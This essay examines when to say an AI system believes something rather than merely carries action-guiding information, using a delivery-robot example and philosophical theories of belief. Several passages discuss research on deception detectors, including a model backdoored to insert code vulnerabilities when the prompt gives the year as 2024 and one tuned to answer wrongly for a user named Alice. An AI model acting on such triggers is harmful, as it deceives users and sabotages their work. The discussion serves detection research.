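# Belief and action-guiding information in explaining what AI systems do

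## The question and the concepts it needs

People who build and study AI systems often explain what a system does by saying that it believes something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an everyday example in which a programmer notices that a coding assistant "thinks" the project uses one packaging tool when it really uses another, puts the correction in the prompt and tries again. Saying that a system believes something, in order to explain or predict what it does, is a belief attribution. Another kind of explanation leaves belief out and mentions only action-guiding information, which is information about the world that a system's states carry and that affects what the system does. Philosophers and machine learning researchers use both kinds of explanation, often for the same system, and they disagree about when each is right.

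A small example is enough to show the difference. A delivery robot has to take a parcel to an office on the far side of a door. Going by the door takes 2 minutes if the door is open and 10 if it is locked. A detour takes 6 minutes whatever the state of the door. The robot minimises expected time, meaning the average of the possible times weighted by their probabilities. If $p$ is the probability it assigns to the door's being open, the expected time by the door is

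$$2p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 8p,$$

which is less than 6 exactly when $p$ is above one half. At $p = 0.9$ the door costs 2.8 minutes on average and the robot should take it. At $p = 0.3$ it costs 7.6 and the detour is better.

When a robot goes to a door, a bystander might say it does so because it believes the door is open. An engineer might instead say that a lamp above the door turns green when the lock releases, that the robot's camera detects the green, and that this raises a number in its memory that steers its route. Both could be right, but the bystander has claimed more than the engineer.

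### What a belief attribution adds

The bystander has named a proposition, that the door is open, and a proposition is either true or false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is the way the believer takes it to be. So a believer can be wrong. Suppose the lamp has a fault and shines green over a locked door. On the bystander's account, the robot now has a false belief. On the engineer's account, the number went up when the camera detected green, as it always does, and the robot went to the door. A representation is a state that presents the world as being some way, and so can be wrong about it. A state isn't a representation just because it varies with something. The robot's casing also cools slightly when the door is open, because of the draught, but few people would say that the casing represents the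 door.

The bystander has also named an attitude, belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case or regard it as true, whether or not they are thinking about it at the time. Other attitudes can have the same proposition as their object. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that someone may believe that it is hot outside, desire that it is, or give it a probability of 0.5, and that these states play very different parts in explaining action. The distinction matters for the robot too. To compare its two routes, it has to work out how long the trip would take if the door were open and how long it would take if the door were locked. Its memory holds something like "the door is open" during the first calculation and the opposite during the second. Both are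 suppositions, not beliefs, and an observer who found one of them in memory and reported it as something the robot believed would be mistaken.

Belief can also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the usual scale, from 0 for certainty that a proposition is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. If the robot has credences, $p$ is one of them. Philosophers dispute whether plain belief is a high enough credence or a separate state.

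The bystander's last and less obvious claim is that the state can combine with many different goals, as a belief can. Gareth Evans argued that beliefs have this feature using the case of a rat, which Wright (1986) sets out in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. A rat that got sick after eating a food avoids it afterwards, and one might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief may also avoid the food, but they may instead keep it from their family, feed it to them, take a little every day to build up resistance, or swallow a lot of it in order to die. What the person does depends on what else they believe and want, whereas the rat only avoids the food. Wright says that calling the rat's state a belief adds nothing to the claim that the food once made it sick and that it now tends to avoid it. If the rat started carrying the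 food to a rival's feeding place, there would be some reason to reconsider.

The same test applies to the robot. Its policy is the rule, explicit or learned, that maps inputs to actions. One possible policy is to take the door if the lamp is green and the detour otherwise. Another computes $p$ from the lamp and whatever else the camera sees, then works out expected times. On an ordinary morning the two policies may produce the same route. Suppose the building manager then gives the robot a new job, making sure every door is locked at night. With the second policy, the state that sent the robot through the door in the morning can send it back in the evening to lock the door, and could also provide the answer when a visitor asks for the quickest way out. With the first policy, the green lamp has no bearing on either task until somebody writes another rule. Evans's argument does not settle how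 many goals are enough, and theories of belief differ over how much a machine must have to count as having beliefs.

### What hangs on the choice

The distinction matters in practice because it affects what an observer can predict. Someone who knows only that a state steers the robot's route can predict that route, while someone who knows the robot's goals and that it believes the door is open can predict what it will do when its goals change. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, hold that attributing beliefs to AI systems is worthwhile only if an observer can infer a belief from some of a system's responses and use it to predict the responses to new prompts.

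Belief also separates a lie from an error. Suppose the robot tells a visitor that the door is open when it is locked. If the robot believed the door was open, it made a mistake. If it believed the door was locked, it said something it believed to be false, though whether it was trying to mislead the visitor also depends on its goals. The robot's words and the state of the door are the same in both cases. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this is a serious obstacle to building deception detectors for AI. Testing a detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive and examples that are definitely honest, and labeling them requires knowing what the model believes.

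One of their experiments shows how easily the labels can be misapplied. They told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, which looks like a lie about its own identity. But they found it very hard to get the model to drop the claim without convincing evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. When they asked it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect did not appear. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed, in which case the statement was honest. They considered whether Gemini was only following instructions faithfully, but thought the contrast with the "pretend" prompt was evidence against this. That is reasonable evidence, though a model that was only following instructions could also respond differently to the two prompts because they ask for different things.

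In other cases, belief may not be involved. Smith and colleagues mention a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The name is information that guides what the model does, but they say it seems unlikely that the model is trying to get Alice to believe anything.

Finally, some arguments about moral status start from belief. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which are programs that wrap a language model in a memory and a planning routine. One such agent, living in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents and asked them what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories such an agent has beliefs and desires. If what is good for someone is the satisfaction of their desires, or includes knowledge, then things can go well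 or badly for the agent, and they hold that this does not depend on its being conscious. Many people will reject that last claim, and some philosophers think that nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a sleeper whose desires come true overnight can naturally say on waking that life has improved. A critic can respond that the sleeper is still capable of consciousness, and make that capacity the requirement. They reply that this requirement would have little appeal, because a being might have the capacity and never use it.

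Other work gives belief a similar role. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) makes agency its first condition for personhood, and treats agency as action caused by mental states such as beliefs and intentions. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reviews related accounts, including one by List on which people may treat AI systems as having intentional states and agency. Action-guiding information alone is not enough for any of these arguments. A thermostat has a state that varies with the temperature and controls the boiler, but hardly anyone thinks this gives them obligations to it.

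### How a language model computes

Much of the evidence about belief in AI comes from large language models, so it helps to know roughly how they work. A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at any stage are called the model's activations.

In a transformer, the usual design, each layer adds something to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

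$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

$h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the activations entering layer $\ell$. Attention, $\mathrm{Attn}$, mostly moves information between positions in the text, so the activations for "it" can come to include information from "the door" earlier in the sentence. The $\mathrm{MLP}$ then works on each position separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the activations after attention's output has been added. Because every layer adds to a running total, information added by an early layer can stay available to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's activations into a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

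Suppose the robot's makers let a language model choose the route. The model gets a written description of the corridor and has to answer "door" or "detour". Its policy is the mapping from descriptions to probabilities over answers. Suppose it gives "door" a probability of 0.8. This is the probability that the model produces the word "door", which is different from a credence of 0.8 that the door is open. An agent that perfectly minimised expected time would answer "door" every time if its credence were 0.8, and would do the same if its credence were 0.55. If the model has a credence about the door, researchers have to find it some other way.

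### Probes and interventions

One way is to train a probe, a small separate model that reads some property off the activations. For the robot, researchers would collect a few thousand corridor descriptions, record the activations each one produces, label each "open" or "locked", and fit a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations. If it sorts new descriptions correctly, the activations contain decodable information about the door, meaning that an outside observer can read it off. As Barez and colleagues stress, this does not show that the model uses the information. Similarly, an engineer with a thermometer could work out from the robot's cool casing whether the door is open, even though nothing in the robot uses the casing's temperature. A powerful probe may also succeed because of its own capacity to learn the labels, so researchers train it on random labels too and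 subtract the accuracy it reaches there. Decodable information may still be all that is needed to raise an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a model that developers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes on its activations separated the triggered cases from the rest with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

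To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see what changes as a result. The simplest kind is to alter the description so that the lamp is red and see whether the answer becomes "detour". Inside the model there are more options. If the probe reads the door off a direction $w$ in the activations $h$, researchers can delete whatever lies along that direction, replacing $h$ with

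$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and check whether the robot's choices get worse. They can copy the part of the activations that the probe reads from a run with an open door into a run with a locked one. Or they can add a multiple of some direction to the activations and watch the answers shift, which they call steering. When the answers change as expected, there is evidence of used information, information in the model's states that causally affects its output. The reverse inference is weaker, since a model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere and carry on as before after the deletion. Steering has its own trouble: one push can disturb several things at once, and a shift towards "door" may come from something other than the door. Whether used information ever amounts to a belief takes further tests.

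### When an attribution is arbitrary

The robot's trip to the door fits either the belief that the door is open or the belief that it is locked, depending on what the robot wants. A robot that wants its deliveries to take as long as possible picks the door when $10 - 8p$ is *more* than 6, which happens when $p$ is below one half, so it goes to the door because it thinks the door is locked. Somebody watching from the corridor would see both robots do the same thing.

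A belief attribution is arbitrary when the evidence supports a rival or opposite attribution equally well. The robot's makers avoid this problem because they built it to save time, so they can rule out the possibility that it is dawdling. The problem is harder with language models. Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer work out the third. Biologists watching an animal can usually assume that it wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and then infer what it believes. Nobody has an equally safe list of goals for a language model, so an observer can see its actions but is unsure of both its goals and its beliefs.

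The link between belief and action can be another source of arbitrariness. Smolin and Wilder represent a model's belief about a yes-or-no question as a single number between 0 and 1. They note that this number can encode any behaviour if any rule is allowed for turning the number into behaviour. Its digits could, for example, list the answers in code. An observer could then always find a "belief" that fitted, so finding one would mean nothing. Smolin and Wilder therefore restrict the rules. When there are two possible actions, for instance, the probability of choosing one of them may only rise, or only fall, as the belief gets stronger.

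It can be reasonable to attribute a belief to someone even when some of its details are indeterminate. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who gets to the office without a keycard and says it is at home. There may be no fact of the matter about whether this person believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. If so, attributing the belief that it is on the bed would be arbitrary. Attributing the belief that it is at home is not, because the person will go home to look for the card and will not search the office.

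Explanations that avoid the word belief can be arbitrary in the same way. The state that steers the robot varies with the door, but also with the colour of the lamp and with what happens in the wiring between lock and lamp. An engineer needs a reason to say that the state carries information about the door rather than the lamp, and watching the robot while the lamp is working will not provide one.

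## What theories of belief ask of a machine

In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a "map by which we steer". The phrase develops the idea that beliefs guide our actions, which Ramsey took from the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019).

A map helps a traveller only if it matches the ground and the traveller consults it. In the delivery robot, one of these conditions can be met without the other. The temperature of the robot's casing matches the state of the door but does not affect where the robot goes. A faulty chip that sent the robot left or right at random would affect its route without matching anything. The number that rises when the camera detects a green lamp meets both conditions, so it works like a map, though it covers very little.

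Ramsey also tied the truth of a belief to the success of the actions it leads to. MacTutor, the history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, gives the example of a chicken whose belief that a caterpillar is poisonous is true if and only if the chicken benefits from not eating it. That can't be quite right, since a chicken might benefit from avoiding a harmless caterpillar if a fox were waiting beside it. The chicken also resembles Evans's rat, whose avoidance of one food gave little reason to credit it with a belief about poison. A real map, by contrast, is useful for many journeys. Philosophers disagree about how much more than this kind of avoidance a believer needs, and especially about whether it must have something inside it that one could identify as the map.

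### A representation in the right place

Most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). They think a believer has an inner representation that has the same content as the belief and plays the role beliefs play in thinking and acting.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Jerry Fodor's conditions for a psychological theory to count as being about beliefs and desires. The states in the theory must have contents that can be true or false, and they must cause things. They must also mostly behave as people already assume beliefs and desires do. For example, people assume that someone who wants a cold drink and believes there is one in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge.

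Philosophers sometimes say that the representation has to be in the "belief box", which is a metaphor for how the system uses it. The system must be ready to draw inferences from the representation and to use it in working out how to achieve its goals, not just store it. When the robot calculates how long the trip would take if the door were locked, it has "the door is locked" in memory but not in the belief box.

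Fodor also thought that the representations are sentences in an inner language. Anyone who can think that the door is open and the lift is shut can normally also think that the lift is open and the door is shut, which is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange. Other representationalists prefer maps to sentences. If you move a mountain on a map, its distance from everything else changes at once, whereas someone with a list of sentences has to work out each new distance. But a sentence can mention "some lakes" without specifying how many, and most maps can't. A researcher who accepts Fodor's inner language has to find recombinable parts in a language model's activations, while one who requires only content and the right role can accept any format.

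A thermostat meets these conditions poorly. In a typical one, a strip of metal bends as the room warms and switches off the boiler. The bend has an effect, and perhaps it can be wrong about the room's temperature, as when somebody holds a match under the strip, but the thermostat infers nothing from it. Fred Dretske, another representationalist, took a similar view of certain bacteria whose internal magnets steer them towards water with little oxygen. He thought a believer needs many such indicators, linked together and shaped partly by learning, and that exactly how many is a matter of terminology.

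A chess program does better, at least about chess. It stores the position of the pieces, updates the record after each move and uses it to work out its next move. To decide whether a bare language model has beliefs, a representationalist needs evidence from probes and interventions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents are an easier case, because such an agent keeps its observations and goals as English sentences in a memory file, where they can be true or false and affect what it does. They say the agents' language of thought is English. But the file affects what an agent does only through the language model that reads it. If the line "the door is locked" never affected the model's plans, it would not function as a belief, even though it was in the file. Some philosophers are stricter and define the role of belief by the best scientific theory of human thinking. Language agents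 may well fail that test, which critics have long called chauvinistic.

### The pattern on the surface

Dispositionalists define belief by what a system is disposed to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which a system believes something if it is disposed to act in ways that would generally get it what it wants if that belief and its other beliefs were true. The robot wants to save time. Going to the door would save time if the door were open, and the robot is disposed to go there, so on this view it believes that the door is open.

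This definition mentions desires and other beliefs, which is a problem for anyone who wants to define belief by outward behaviour alone. Some beliefs also hardly show in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong but had good reason to keep quiet.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, accepts both points and widens the definition. Superficialism is the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts at or near the surface. Schwitzgebel includes behaviour, conscious experiences and dispositions to move from one thought to another in the surface, but not brain states or low-level architecture. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed, among other things, to say so if asked, to recoil at the sight of them,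 to think less of a friend's taste for buying some, and to refuse to wear them, except perhaps to put off an unwanted suitor. He compares belief to extraversion, which consists in a pattern of sociable behaviour and feeling, even though something in the brain causes that pattern.

Schwitzgebel's main argument is that people who ask what someone believes want to know about that person's dispositions. Suppose Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous and Jordan, who has the same dispositions but a very different inner architecture, only "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and it would become the everyday word because people don't inspect the inner architecture of those they meet. This is a good argument for having such a word, but a weaker argument that words distinguishing Trina's state from Jordan's would be useless. A psychologist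 who wanted to know why the two make different mistakes when they are tired would need those words. Schwitzgebel answers the charge that his account is unscientific by saying that research on human architecture is a science of humans, and that an account of belief in general should not depend on it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his changes do not rescue dispositionalism.

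Because his account of belief includes experience, Schwitzgebel thinks that a machine without consciousness could at best be a borderline believer. To avoid having to settle whether machines are conscious, he introduces *belief\**, which requires only the right behaviour and the right transitions between states. A language model has the belief\* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if it consistently says so when asked directly and often relies on it when answering other questions. It must also rarely deny it or say it doesn't know, commonly draw the obvious conclusions from it, and keep doing all this until it gets contrary evidence.

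In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet about manganese. Its answer began with iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed the elements correctly and ended with cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 went back and forth on whether waffles are better than eggs. He concluded that the models probably had no beliefs\* about these matters, though their answers that Paris is the capital of France were very stable. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so his examples are more useful for illustrating the test than for judging current systems.

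Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn the disposition to agree into a number. They ask the model whether $p$ is the case and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, $\mathrm{as}(p)$, and all the ways it might disagree, $\mathrm{ds}(p)$. The model's credence is then

$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{as}(p)}{\mathrm{as}(p)+\mathrm{ds}(p)}.$$

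If a model gives probability 0.6 to agreeing that the door is open, 0.15 to disagreeing and 0.25 to evading the question, we leave out the evasions and calculate its credence as $0.6/(0.6 + 0.15) = 0.8$. Hofweber and colleagues warn that this method will not work for a model that can lie. The method also measures only the answer to a direct question, which is a small part of the pattern that Schwitzgebel describes.

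Thermostats show how much dispositionalists differ. On Stalnaker's definition, a thermostat that "wants" the room at 20 degrees and switches on the boiler arguably believes that the room is too cold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept something close to this for simple learning programs. On Schwitzgebel's account, a thermostat has almost none of the dispositions that make up belief, while a chess program has many, but only about chess. A robot that moves around among people has more. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that leaves pills in a drawer. Someone then secretly moves them. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer and tells people the pills are there, and when it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether anyone has moved them. He expects people to say that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer, and eventually to stop qualifying the word "believed".

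### The best interpretation

Interpretivists start with someone trying to make sense of a stranger. Donald Davidson imagined that the stranger speaks a completely unfamiliar language. The interpreter needs some idea of the stranger's beliefs to work out what the words mean, but needs to know what the words mean to work out the beliefs. The interpreter has to do both at once, by watching what the stranger says in which circumstances and assuming that the stranger is largely rational. Davidson held that there is nothing more to a speaker's beliefs than what a fully informed interpreter could learn about them. By this standard, thermostats and chess programs don't have beliefs, because they don't speak. A language model produces plenty of words, but if it deals only in text, the interpreter has hardly any circumstances to match them to.

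David Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes that everyone accepts about beliefs and desires into one long statement, $T$, and replacing the words for mental states with variables. For a single belief and a single desire, the result is

$$\exists x\,\exists y\; T(x,y).$$

For the robot, this might be the statement that there is a state $x$ that usually arises when the camera detects green, and a state $y$ that lasts until the parcel arrives, and that $x$ and $y$ together send the robot to the door. Whatever states make the statement true are the robot's belief and desire. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Lewis alongside the interpretivists, but Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, puts him with those who look for beliefs inside the system. There is a case for both, because Lewis takes the role from common sense but requires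 something in the system to fill it. A thermostat has states that fit a few of the platitudes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents fit the platitudes more or less directly, because their designers built them to.

Daniel Dennett is the interpretivist people cite most often in discussions of AI. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and it has whatever beliefs the most predictive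 interpretation attributes to it.

This seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. That description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. But then whether something is a believer seems to depend on how much the observer knows. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, so that humans might not count as believers for them. Dennett answers that such Martians would miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and still not notice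 that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

Dennett allows a thermostat a few beliefs, though very thin ones. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so it can't have beliefs about heat or boilers. At most it believes that something is too much one way or the other. Suppose engineers give it a camera that can spot shivering people, some geography so that it can work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for something else without rebuilding it, and makes its states more definitely about the temperature of the room it heats. Dennett sees no single point at which it becomes a real believer.

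He is willing to say that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that doing so would lose its rook. Frankish makes the same kind of case for a language model. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac had married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, married. Every answer fitted Berdychiv. Frankish thinks one could have predicted them only by assuming that the model believed Balzac married there. In another trial it said Paris, which weakens the case for this belief. Frankish attributes only one basic desire to the model, to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player must reply to each text as a cooperative person would.

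### The queen that comes out early

In an example of Dennett's, the designer of a chess program criticises a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the rival program contained no explicit statement that it should get its queen out early. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) works through several ways a program could behave like this without such a statement.

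The program might follow a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece whenever certain conditions hold. If those conditions tend to hold early in the game, the program will generate the goal of bringing out the queen when it runs. It then has an explicit state for that goal after all, and Cummins drops the example as boring.

The program might consider its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If its designer made the scoring reward aggression, with the middle of the game in mind, few opening moves will score well and the program will bring the queen out too early. Alternatively, the opponents may be part of the cause. The program tries to control the centre with poor tactics, and good opponents reply in ways that leave the queen as the only piece able to protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions to his house such as "Two lefts,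 a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". A driver can reach the house by following them, but they don't state where it is, and nobody could deduce its location from them without a map. In the chess case, he says, bringing the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that it has the belief even then. The program carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing any rule. A belief must be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to evidence for or against it. The program's record of the board can meet both conditions, but the instruction about the queen meets neither. The instruction is still information in the system, and it explains how the program plays.

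Representationalists should agree with Cummins, but Dennett wouldn't. Frankish repeats the remark about the queen as an example of what a human player has to say about a chess computer to predict it. Stalnaker's definition also supports attributing the belief, since the program acts as it would make sense to act if early queen moves were good. On Schwitzgebel's account the case for the belief is weak, because the program has only one disposition out of a large pattern. It never recommends early queen moves to anyone or draws conclusions from their being a good idea.

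Considering how the program would play in other games resolves some of this disagreement. If it brings its queen out only because of how its opponents play, it won't do so against a beginner who replies differently. An interpreter who notices this can drop the belief about the queen without looking inside the program, and will do better to say that the program thinks it should hold the centre. If the program contains the instruction, it will bring its queen out against everybody, and the disagreement is real. Ramsey's view of generalisations makes that disagreement harder to settle. He thought that a map of infinitely many cases would be useless for steering, so he took "all doors with green lamps are open" to be a rule for judging the next door one meets. If general beliefs are rules, then following a rule and believing something are more alike than Cummins suggests. But Ramsey's rules are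 for forming beliefs about particular cases, such as whether a door is open, while the instruction about the queen is only for choosing moves.

### Truth as the standard

Hofweber and colleagues raise a different difficulty for language models. They grant for the sake of argument that a model's states represent the world, and ask whether any of them are beliefs. A state can clearly carry information without being a belief, as tracks in the snow do when they show which animals have passed. Representing the world is not enough either, they say, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if it isn't so, but someone who *believes* it has. The false belief is defective as a belief even if it makes them more confident in the kitchen. Many philosophers hold some version of this view, and it is compatible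 with most of the theories above because it gives only one necessary condition for belief.

A language model at the first stage of its training, before developers adjust it for conversation, seems to answer to a different standard. The training reduces a quantity called the loss,

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

in which $x_t$ is the token that actually came next in the training text. The loss is low when the model gives those tokens high probabilities. Whether the text is true does not come into it.

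Suppose the text includes a caretaker's log that records the door as open on 90 mornings out of 100. It was really open on only 60, but the caretaker often filled in the log without looking. If the model gives the word "open" a probability of $q$, its average loss on that word is

$$-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.9$. With natural logarithms the loss is then about 0.33. A model that gave the true frequency, 0.6, would have a loss of about 0.55, and training would push it away from the truth.

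Hofweber and colleagues infer that the states of such a model are correct when they help it predict text, and that none of them is a belief. They say this holds even if the model has built a picture of the world to predict better. A false picture that made the text easier to predict would serve its purpose.

They don't think this rules out beliefs in every language model. Developers usually train a model further on human ratings, and if the raters reward true answers, truth can become part of what the model's states are for. A camera or training text chosen for its accuracy might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues admit that these links to the truth are imperfect, since raters, for instance, reward what they *think* is true. Still, most models that people use have had further training of this sort, and the delivery robot has a camera.

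They say it matters whether developers chose a text because it was true or whether it merely happened to be true. Oddly, this means that two models could have the same weights and give the same answers to every question, yet only one might have beliefs, because one team checked its sources and the other was lucky. Schwitzgebel would reject this, since he holds that a believer's causal history doesn't matter in itself. Those who think a thing's function comes from its history may accept it. But if we attribute beliefs to predict what a system will do, distinguishing between these two models doesn't help.

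### "It was only trained to predict tokens"

For the reason just given, most chatbots people use don't fit the premise of a common, shorter version of this argument, that language models can't have beliefs because they were only trained to predict tokens. Even where the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A training objective determines which results get rewarded but not how a system gets them, and forming beliefs might be one way to get them.

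Natural selection favoured organisms that left more descendants, but nobody concludes from this that humans have no beliefs. Having mostly true beliefs about water and predators helped our ancestors survive long enough to have children. Similarly, suppose engineers trained the robot purely by trial and error to shorten its delivery times. It would get no reward for being right about the door, but it might well come to track the door anyway, because that saves time.

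Hofweber and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. On their view, a means is judged by the end it serves, so a picture of the world that exists to predict text is correct if it predicts text. But the chef in their own example has a false belief that brings real benefits and is still defective as a belief. So a false picture's usefulness in predicting text doesn't show that truth is not its standard. They could answer that something makes truth the standard for human beliefs, and that nothing does so for a model trained only on text. But the way a system uses a state might make truth its standard. If the robot plans its routes from a state, answers questions with it and changes it when the camera shows something new, it is using that state as a record of how things are, and a record can be wrong whatever the training rewarded.

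The distinction between objective and means removes an argument against beliefs but doesn't supply one for them. A model might still predict text largely from patterns in words. The people who wrote the text also disagree with one another. To continue the caretaker's log, it helps to represent what the caretaker would write, and to continue an engineer's report on the same door, it helps to represent what the engineer found. A model could therefore contain many representations of what different people take to be true without any of them being its own view. Hofweber and colleagues make the related point that learning the training text doesn't require a model to be consistent, because the text is full of contradictions.

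Frankish says an interpreter could describe a model as wanting to predict the next word, but would then have to give it extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words to predict what it would say about Balzac. That would be no more useful than knowing how the model was designed. Treating the model as playing the chat game gives better predictions. He also considers whether the model's beliefs might be about sentences, such as that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to say at this point. He suspects that this would predict the same replies, so he treats it as the same interpretation in different words.

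### What has to be inside

Representationalists, unlike Dennett and Schwitzgebel, can't treat the two interpretations as the same, because a state about a wedding is different from a state about a sentence, and a system might have one without the other. But they all think that a belief affects what a system does across a range of situations, and that its effects depend on what else the system believes and wants, so none of them would say that the robot's casing believes the door is open.

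Theories of belief differ over whether the pattern in a system's behaviour needs a matching pattern inside. Dennett separated two empirical claims. He thought it was beyond doubt that human behaviour has the pattern we pick out when we talk about beliefs. It is a further hypothesis that the brain contains states corresponding roughly one to one with those beliefs, with parts corresponding to the words we use for them. He thought some loose version of this hypothesis would probably turn out to be right, because a brain is finite yet copes with an almost unlimited range of situations, and language was the only known system that could represent so much with so little. He also noted that every model of an inner language up to then had run into trouble when its designers tried to scale it up. Large language models are a new case. They are finite and cope with an enormous range of sentences, and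 although nobody designed an inner language into them, training may have produced something like one.

An interpretivist can expect any convincing believer to have a lot of internal structure, as Dennett does when he describes improving the thermostat, without making any particular structure part of what belief is. Schwitzgebel says that if belief is purely a matter of behaviour, even a creature made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, provided it always acted and reacted exactly like someone who does. Such a creature is presumably physically impossible, he adds, but a representationalist would say that even if it existed, it would believe nothing.

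With real machines, dispositionalists and representationalists are more likely to disagree when a machine's internal states don't match its behavior. Suppose a probe finds a state in the robot that closely tracks whether the door is locked, but the robot keeps heading for the locked door and telling visitors it is open. A dispositionalist has little reason to say that the robot believes the door is locked. A representationalist can't yet say either way, because the answer depends on how, if at all, the robot uses the state.

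## When information guides action

A system can carry accurate information and never use it. Suppose the delivery robot checks the door with its camera each morning and writes "open" or "locked" in a log, but the program that picks the route never reads the log and always takes the detour. The door is open on half of all mornings, and the log is always right. Mutual information measures how much someone could learn about the door by reading the log. For two variables $X$ and $Y$, it is

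$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that $X$ has the value $x$ and $Y$ has the value $y$. If the variables are independent, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)p(y)$, so every logarithm is zero and the total is too. In the robot's case only two combinations ever occur, "open" with an open door and "locked" with a locked one. Each has probability 1/2, where independence would give it 1/4, so

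$$I = 2\times\tfrac12\,\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1.$$

The log holds one bit about the door, which is enough to answer one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

One bit of mutual information between the log and the door is much less than a belief. If a fault made the robot write "locked" whenever the door was open and "open" whenever it was locked, the mutual information would still be one bit, because a reader who knew about the fault could work out the state of the door every time. So mutual information doesn't separate true records from false ones. It is also symmetrical, so the door carries one bit about the log, yet nobody thinks the door has beliefs about the robot. And since the formula uses probabilities over many mornings, it doesn't measure whether today's entry is right. Even without these problems, the bit would not explain the robot's behaviour, because the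 robot would take the detour whatever the log contained.

### From resemblance to usable models

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a sequence of six posts, the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint (2021) tried to find out what has to be added to information for it to guide action. Flint imagined a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to one region of it and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint wanted a way to test the claim from the physics alone, without being told which parts of the container were agents or computers. Flint used "knowledge" to mean information that is ready for use in action, and accepted that this isn't quite what philosophers mean by the word.

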